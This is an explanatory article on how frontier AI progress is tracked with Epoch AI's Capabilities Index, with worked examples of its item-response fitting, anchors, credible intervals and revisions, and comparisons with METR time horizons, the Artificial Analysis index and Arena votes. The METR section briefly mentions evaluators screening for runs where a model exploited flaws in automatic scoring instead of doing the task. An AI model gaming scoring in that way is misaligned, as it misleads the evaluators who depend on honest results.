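# Tracking frontier AI capability with aggregate indices, and how steady the trend has been

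## Why combine many benchmarks into one number?

An aggregate capability index combines an AI model's results on many tests into a single number. People who track AI progress plot these numbers against the models' release dates to see how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, computes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from about 40 tests. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

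A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on different models. The tasks may be school arithmetic problems, multiple-choice science questions, or bugs in real software that the model has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

Most of the interest is in frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of any model when released. Since September 2024, many of these have been reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This greatly improves scores on some tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without such a chain. In results that Epoch AI published, it solved 22% of a set of mock competition math problems without one and 58% when allowed a long one.

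### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, reports that it sometimes takes only months.

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is an early example of a benchmark that became too easy to measure progress. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers gave the problems to children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%, and to their own model, which scored 55%. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92%, which left little room for improvement. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released sixteen months later, scored 91%, so the two models look about equally capable on this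 test. On the mock competition problems, which are much harder, Epoch AI recorded 1% for GPT-4 and 7% for GPT-4o mini.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have also risen, though this benchmark was far harder to begin with. It started as 50 unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, the hardest part of a larger set. A typical problem in that set takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take several days (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3% of the Tier 4 problems, and most other leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). The record then rose to 19% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and, in January 2026, to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached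 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, so later scores are not exactly comparable with earlier ones. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new set and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the company's flagship model with a score of 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and do not count towards the score, so 98% would mean one miss among the other 41. Days later *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. About fourteen months passed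 between the first scores clearly above zero and saturation.

A test also distinguishes poorly between models that score near the bottom of its range. In Epoch AI's results, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Medium 3, two models from spring 2025, both scored 0% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, but they scored 8% and 32% on the mock competition problems. The same model can even score at the ceiling of one mathematics benchmark and near the floor of another within weeks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%).

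Scores just above the floor are also noisy, because they rest on few correct answers. Each problem in the original Tier 4 was worth about two percentage points. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an Epoch AI newsletter post about a round of high-effort tests, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus six points, so its lead over a version of GPT-5.2 that scored 17% was too small to show that it was better at mathematics.

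Between the extremes, scores tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while a model is too weak for the test, climb steeply once its capability roughly matches the difficulty, and flatten again near the top. Only scores on the steep part carry much information about capability. The online essay *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates the difference using a simplified statistical model. In that model, a score away from the ceiling fixes a hypothetical AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, whereas a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of 4 points. According to the essay, real scores vary less near the ends of the curve than the calculation assumes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

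A benchmark's floor and ceiling also need not be 0% and 100%. Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Some models have scored below chance. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, because the model often failed to put its answer in the required format.

A single test can't track progress over many years because it only distinguishes models within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2, from 2019, and its predecessor GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A graph of FrontierMath scores would therefore stay flat for years, climb steeply, and then flatten again,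 and the flat stretches would reflect the range of the test rather than a halt in progress.

### Why a plain average fails

The obvious remedy, averaging each model's scores over many benchmarks, is hard to apply because models are rarely tested on the same ones. Ho and colleagues' data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but include scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, or about a fifth, even after they dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

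The gaps follow a pattern because evaluators concentrate on new models and on tests that still separate them. Epoch AI began its own testing with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. It added the mock competition problems as MATH Level 5 neared saturation, and then added FrontierMath. As a result, old models have been scored mostly on easy tests and new models mostly on hard ones.

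Suppose there are three models, each clearly better than the one before, and four tests of rising difficulty. Evaluators gave each model the two tests whose difficulty suited models of its time.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 90% | 40% | not run | not run | 65% |
| Newer | not run | 80% | 20% | not run | 50% |
| Newest | not run | not run | 70% | 10% | 40% |

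The average scores fall even though the models improve. Older averages 15 points more than Newer, although Newer scored twice as much on the only test they both took. Counting missing results as zero gives the same wrong order, with Older at 32.5%, Newer at 25% and Newest at 20%. Comparing models only on shared tests works for consecutive models, but it can't compare Older with Newest because they have no test in common.

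The same thing happens with real models. Epoch AI published a table of results on three mathematics benchmarks. In it, GPT-5 scores 87% on the mock competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, an average of 56%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model from 2024, has only one score in the table, 91% on GSM8K, so a plain average would put it 35 points above GPT-5.

Filling in every gap would correct the models' order, but the averages still wouldn't reliably show how fast models are improving. If someone ran all the missing tests, the full scores might be 90, 40, 2 and 0 for Older, 99, 80, 20 and 1 for Newer, and 100, 97, 70 and 10 for Newest. The averages are then about 33, 50 and 69. The second step (19 points) is a little larger than the first (17), so progress seems to have sped up. Adding three more tests with the same scores as Easy changes the averages to about 57, 71 and 82. The steps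 are now 14 and 11 points, so progress seems to have slowed, even though only the mix of tests changed.

This happens because a ten-point gain on one test does not mean the same improvement as a ten-point gain on another. Between Newer and Newest, the score rises by one point on Easy and fifty on Hard, though both gains reflect the same improvement. The forum post *General capability* goes further and argues that benchmark data reliably rank models but show little else, so a higher score suggests a better model but not how much better. If that is right, we can't say how fast AI is progressing without a scale on which equal distances mean equal gains, and averaging percentages does not provide one.

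An aggregate index like Epoch AI's compares models through the tests they share with other models. In the table above, Older and Newest have no test in common, but Newer links them because it shares Medium with Older and Hard with Newest. With enough of these links, a statistical model that assumes scores follow an S-curve can estimate every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together on one scale. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A good score on a hard test then counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a value.

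The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives some support for this, finding that the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks agree fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that does well in one field usually does well in others. However, Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

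### What people want from the trend

In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it aimed to track capability over longer spans of time, which might reveal changes in the pace of progress. The simplest use of such an index is forecasting. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their paper's original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and extended that rate three years ahead to October 2028. They call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Progress could be slower than forecast if growth in computing power slows, or faster if AI systems contribute to AI research.

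That second possibility is why many people watch the slope closely. If AI systems came to automate the research that improves them, progress might accelerate sharply, and Epoch AI hopes that an index would give early warning. In tests on simulated data, its method could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, though Ho and colleagues also report frequent false alarms. They also used the scale to estimate how quickly developers learn to do more with less computing power. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold.

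An index could also be used in policy. A rule that applied to every model above a certain score on one benchmark would soon apply to every new model, because benchmarks saturate. A threshold on an index would stay useful for longer. However, Epoch AI refits all values together whenever it adds data, so a model's value can shift slightly even when its own results have not changed. A model just below the threshold could therefore move above it after a refit.

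For most of these purposes, trackers look only at record models, meaning those that scored higher at release than every earlier model. Not every frontier model is a record model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was one of the most capable models of its day when it came out in February 2025, but Epoch AI scored it at about 136 in an early edition of the ECI, below the score of about 141 for o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. Leaving such models out keeps the focus on the best that anyone could do at a given date, so a run of small or cheap releases does not lower the curve. The trend line is the straight line that best fits the record models' scores against their release dates, and its slope is the number of index points gained per year.

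"Steady" progress along such a line could mean that the slope stays constant, that the record models lie close to the line, or that a line through the earlier records predicts the later ones. Progress can be steady in one of these senses but not the others. For example, records may lie close to a line that bends halfway, but a forecast made just before the bend will be wrong.

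## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put all models on one scale?

The ECI starts from a formula for the S-curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the formula from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. Testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. In the ECI, the students are AI models and the exams are benchmarks. The formula needs three numbers:

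- Capability, one number per model, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI.
- Difficulty, one number per benchmark: the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- Slope, also one number per benchmark: how fast the expected score rises around that point.

They combine as follows, where exp is the exponential function:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. As capability rises above the difficulty, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches 100%. As capability falls below the difficulty, the term grows and the score approaches 0%.

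Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
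| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For example, a model at ECI 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of WeirdML. Multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.368, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.368)) is 0.59. (The slopes in the table are rounded, so the same sum for ARC-AGI at ECI 140 gives 24% instead of 25%.)

Going from ECI 140 to 150 adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and only 20 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI separates models in this range more sharply. But ARC-AGI also nears its maximum score sooner. By the formula, a model at ECI 165 should score about 98% on ARC-AGI, which leaves little room for better models to score higher, and about 83% on WeirdML.

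### Comparing models that share no benchmark

An invented example shows how the formula connects models that never took the same test. Suppose that there is an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 0.1, and that three models have these scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not run |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not run | 50% |

Solving the formula for capability shows that a model's capability minus the test's difficulty equals the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score), divided by the slope. A's 50% on the easy test gives zero, so A's capability equals that test's difficulty. B's 88% gives 1.99/0.1, so B is about 20 points above A. On the hard test, B's 12% puts it about 20 points below the difficulty, and C's 50% puts C at the difficulty. C is therefore about 20 points above B and 40 above A.

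The same steps show that the hard test is 40 points harder than the easy one. They also fill in the missing cells with expected scores of about 2% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one.

In this example, the comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had an unlucky run and scored 8% on the hard test instead of 12%, C would appear to be 44 points above A instead of 40. Any other model connected to A only through that score would move by the same four points. If ten models had taken both tests, most of their random errors would cancel out.

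The example also assumes that the slopes are known, but in practice the fit estimates them from the same scores. If the hard test's slope were 0.2, B's 12% would put it only 10 points below C, and nothing in the table rules this out. A fourth model that had taken both tests would help. The distance between it and B is the same on both tests, so comparing the gap between their scores on each test would show which slope is steeper, and by how much.

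This is why Ho and colleagues call sufficient overlap the main practical constraint on the method. The method is weakest on new benchmarks because few models do well on them at first. Most of the scores then lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a slightly too hard test and a far too hard one produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

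*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, had a more severe version of this problem. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one and includes groups of humans as test-takers. Scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the fit gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions about which test-takers should rank above others. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently than the other six runs did. Estimating a single ability per model takes far less data, so the ECI should be more stable.

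### Which scores go in

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Overview* put the number of benchmarks in the index at 41. By September, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with ECI values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself and takes scores for another 32 from public leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as GSM8K, it uses the scores that developers reported for their own models.

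Developers may report only the results that make their models look good. Epoch AI acknowledges this and relies on the other two groups of scores to limit the bias, since those scores appear whether they are good or bad. The index excludes benchmarks that produce ratings from head-to-head votes, because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. It also excludes models released before 2023, because Epoch AI has too few scores for them.

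Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales some scores so that the floor and ceiling are the same on every test. On a test with four options per question, the guessing score of 25% becomes 0%, and a score of 40% becomes 20%. Epoch AI found faults in 40% of the problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4, so the best achievable score was 60%, and a score of 30% becomes 50%.

Epoch AI treats the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks in the fit. If a model has scores on both, Epoch AI uses only the score on the corrected version. No model therefore links the two versions directly, so they are connected only through other benchmarks.

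A model gets an ECI only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. This rule is stricter than the one Epoch AI still used in September 2026, which accepted any four scores. Under the old rule, a model could qualify with four near-perfect scores on easy tests, which would show little more than that it was too capable for those tests to measure.

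Epoch AI uses no other data in the fit, such as release dates, developer names, training time or computing power. If the best models' scores lie close to a straight line over time, that is a finding about the models, because the method does not assume it.

Unlike the original index, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes up for sparse data by assuming that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, and that the expected gain grows with the time between releases. Scores can override this assumption, but where there are few scores, some of the upward trend comes from the assumption.

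The shape of the ECI's trend line still depends on the S-shaped formula, which defines what counts as an equal step. Under this formula, going from 12% to 50% on a test adds as many points as going from 50% to 88%. A different S-shaped formula would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which might bend a straight trend line a little.

### The original fit

Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares. Starting with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, a computer adjusted the values to minimise the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores. This took a few seconds at most. A small penalty on large values, known as regularisation, discouraged extreme estimates.

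Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI rescales such values to a more convenient range.

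The scores came partly from tests that Epoch AI ran with a consistent setup, and partly from outside sources whose setups varied from model to model. The paper leaves out systems built around a particular benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and many teams have written software specifically to help models do well on it. Including those results would make the underlying models look more capable than they are. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its five authors work there, though Epoch AI describes the ECI as its own independent product and has published the code.

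Ho and colleagues checked the fit in several ways. Changing the minimum number of benchmarks per model left the results very similar. They also compared the fitted scores with the actual ones. The fit explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is encouraging, but the same scores were used to make the fit and to check it, so the figures don't show how well it would predict new ones.

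A more basic limitation is that the method uses one score per benchmark. Standard IRT uses the result on every question, but many benchmarks publish only totals. The way questions are grouped into benchmarks therefore affects ECI scores. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much. FrontierMath already enters the ECI in two parts, Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4.

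The paper's error bars are also hard to interpret because their width does not correspond to any stated probability. To find the uncertainty in one model's capability, Ho and colleagues moved the estimate away from its best value until the total error of the fit had risen by 5%, a threshold they chose.

### The Bayesian fit

Epoch AI has since replaced this method with a Bayesian model. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced the change in a report dated 4 November 2026, which is listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Barry had already published a Bayesian version of the index, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab followed when it rebuilt the index in August 2026. ECI values from September 2026 or earlier come from the older method.

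A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. It then gives more weight to the combinations of values that would make the observed scores likely. This produces a distribution of plausible values for each model and benchmark, whereas least squares gives a single best value.

Epoch AI uses priors for capability and difficulty that are so wide and flat that they favour no particular value. It estimates each benchmark's slope partly from the other benchmarks' results. The fit also estimates how much slopes usually differ, so a benchmark with few results gets a fairly typical slope unless its scores clearly indicate a different one.

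The fit also needs to know how far a real score may stray from the expected one. Epoch AI describes this scatter with a beta distribution, a family of probability curves that lie entirely between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which the fit estimates from the data. The noise level is the standard deviation (the typical size of a miss) when the expected score is 50%, and the scatter shrinks towards both ends of the curve:

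standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

With a noise level of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999.

Ordinary least squares gives a five-point prediction error the same weight wherever it occurs. The Bayesian fit gives it more weight on less noisy benchmarks, and more near the maximum score than in the middle of the range.

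Epoch AI's noise rule changes how precisely a nearly saturated benchmark can measure capability. The uncertainty in capability from one score is roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by the steepness of the curve. Under Epoch AI's rule, this uncertainty is about 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* used the same noise level along the whole curve and calculated a more than fivefold increase.

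To get the final values, Epoch AI draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with more plausible sets drawn more often. The three quantities depend heavily on one another. If a benchmark is harder in one set, for instance, the models that did well on it usually have to be more capable in that set. Epoch AI therefore runs a short pilot to learn these dependencies before the main fit, which draws 1,000 sets in each of four separate runs. If the runs don't agree closely enough, Epoch AI repeats the fit with more draws.

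A model's published ECI is its average over all the draws. The 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the draws, so if the fit's assumptions are right, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside the interval.

Every draw contains a value for every model, so one can also count how often one model ranks above another. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. If two models were scored on the same tests, an error in the estimated difficulty of those tests shifts both values in the same direction. Their intervals may then overlap widely even if one model ranks higher in nearly every draw.

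### Anchors and intervals

In each draw, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lands on 130 and GPT-5 on 150. These two models, the anchors of the ECI, have no intervals only because Epoch AI fixes their values. Their benchmark scores are as noisy as those of other models. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the two anchors, so uncertainty about GPT-5's capability widens the other models' intervals.

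Intervals therefore tend to be narrow between the anchors and wider outside them. The earlier method used the same anchors, and the September 2026 edition shows this pattern. Epoch AI gave o1 a value of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, less than three points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model from April 2026, had a value of 161.7 and an interval about twice as wide, from 159.0 to 164.9. GPT-4 had a value of 126.2 and an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, which just includes the value of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later.

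Distance from the anchors only partly explains the wide intervals. Older models also have fewer scores on tests that suit them, and the newest models may have few scores at all. LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from February 2023, had an interval of almost 18 points.

At the top of the scale, these intervals are wider than the gaps between successive records. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so the change of leader may be noise.

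### How revisions move old scores

A refit can change a model's index value even if nobody has retested the model. If several new models do worse than expected on an old benchmark, the refit may raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which then raises the index value of every older model that did well on it. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks are added.

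We can estimate the size of these changes from the table of capabilities in Ho and colleagues' paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in that table and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 23.8 ECI points. GPT-4 is 0.21 units, or 5 points, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puts it at 125.0. The table below compares the converted values with the September 2026 edition.

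| Model | Ho and colleagues (2025), converted | September 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | not yet released | 161.7 | – |

The comparison is rough because the paper's figures are rounded and often refer to one setting of a model, such as GPT-5 at high effort. Still, the changes are small. Of the 15 models the paper lists besides the two anchors, ten moved by a point or less. The largest change was the 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.

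Changes of this size can reverse the order of models with close scores. Claude Opus 4 was just below o1 in the paper but just above it in September 2026, and GPT-4.5 moved above o1-mini. The changes can also affect how fast progress appears over short periods. The gap between GPT-4 and o1 hardly changed, from 16.2 points to 16.5, but the gap between o1 and GPT-5 fell from 8.8 points to 7.3. The gain over those last eight months therefore looks about a sixth smaller than it did in the paper.

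Early editions of the ECI scored a model separately at each setting, such as medium or high reasoning effort. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, Epoch AI had moved to a single value per model by March 2026. For each benchmark, Epoch AI now uses the highest score the model reached with any setting or provider. It combines results only from models with the same name and release date, so the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o remain separate.

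In an earlier edition, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 mini at 142.0 on medium effort and GPT-5 nano at 138.8 on high effort. In September 2026, the two models scored 145.9 and 141.1. New data and refits explain some of the increase, but a model's best results will also usually be higher than its results at one fixed setting.

The upper anchor changed as well. A value of 150 used to mean GPT-5 at medium effort, and it now means GPT-5's best score on each benchmark, which is harder to match. As a result, a model between the anchors that had been tested in only one setting would drop slightly, even though its benchmark scores were the same.

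Taking the best result also favours models that evaluators have tested in many settings, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be high partly by luck. If a model's best coding score comes from one setting and its best mathematics score from another, its ECI reflects a combination of scores that the model didn't achieve in any single setting.

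## How do other trackers measure the frontier, and do they agree with Epoch?

The ECI has no natural unit. A value of 150 means only that a model is level with GPT-5 on the benchmarks for which Epoch AI has scores. Three other widely used trackers use different evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people to complete. The company Artificial Analysis averages scores on a chosen set of tests, and the website Arena asks its visitors to vote on models' answers.

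### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR describes its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

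Next, METR connects the model to a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. After adjusting the harness on a small set of practice tasks, METR runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and scores the results automatically. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It has the same S-shape as the ECI's:

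expected success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(time horizon / task length)))

The logarithm counts doublings, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from four to eight. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7. The formula gives an expected success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. The expected rate reaches 80% on tasks of about 30 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon. With a flatter curve, the 50% and 80% horizons would be further apart.

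The main difference from the ECI is that Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes people, before any model attempts it. METR's approach only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

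A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

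### Where the time horizon stops working

To find the point where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has run short of them. In January, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or longer, and five take 16 hours or longer.

If the slope is again 0.7 and the five longest tasks all last 16 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve two or three of them, while a model with a 64-hour horizon should solve four. One or two lucky runs could therefore quadruple the estimated horizon. On one-hour tasks, the two models would score 94% and 99%, so the many short tasks hardly help to tell them apart.

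In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for setting an upper bound. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

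The 80% horizon remains measurable for longer because it falls at shorter task lengths. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the other 26. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

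Changing the tasks also changes the results. With the January set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The added long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. It warned that such choices matter more as models approach the limit of the task set.

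Other critics doubt that the measure means much even within its range. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He also calls the tasks unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR concedes much of the criticism about realism. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

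METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour limit applied to the older task set. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but that figure is third-hand and has no confidence interval.

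### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis itself runs the same tests on each model, which avoids the gaps in Epoch AI's data. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the scores. Version 4.0, from January 2026, used ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning.

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index, and the calculation doesn't adjust for test difficulty. A point on an easy test counts as much as a point on a hard one with the same weight. The index also saturates when its tests do, so the company regularly replaces tests and issues a new version.

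The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. A later model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be four points better than Astra on the same tests, but it would appear four points worse on a chart that joined the two versions and plotted Astra at 61.

Models don't all lose the same number of points when an index changes its tests, so subtracting eight points from every older score wouldn't correct for the change. Suppose an index averages two tests, and its publisher replaces the first with a harder one. Model X scores 95% on the old test, 50% on the test that stays and 20% on the new one. Model Y scores 85%, 55% and 40%. X's average falls from 72.5 to 35 and Y's from 70 to 47.5, so X loses 15 points more than Y and drops behind it.

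To extend the series backwards, the company would have to run older models on the new tests. Some of those models are no longer available, and many of the rest would score near zero on the hardest tests. The ECI handles this better because it keeps old and new benchmarks in the same fit.

### Arena ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests:

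chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 200 points gives it 76%. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the actual votes most likely. Like the ECI, this method can compare models that were never paired directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A's rating is 200 points above C's.

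Arena's voters may prefer a long, confident or flattering answer to a correct one. On a difficult problem, they may be unable to tell which answer is right. Arena publishes ratings that adjust for length and formatting, but these adjustments can't account for whether voters checked the mathematics.

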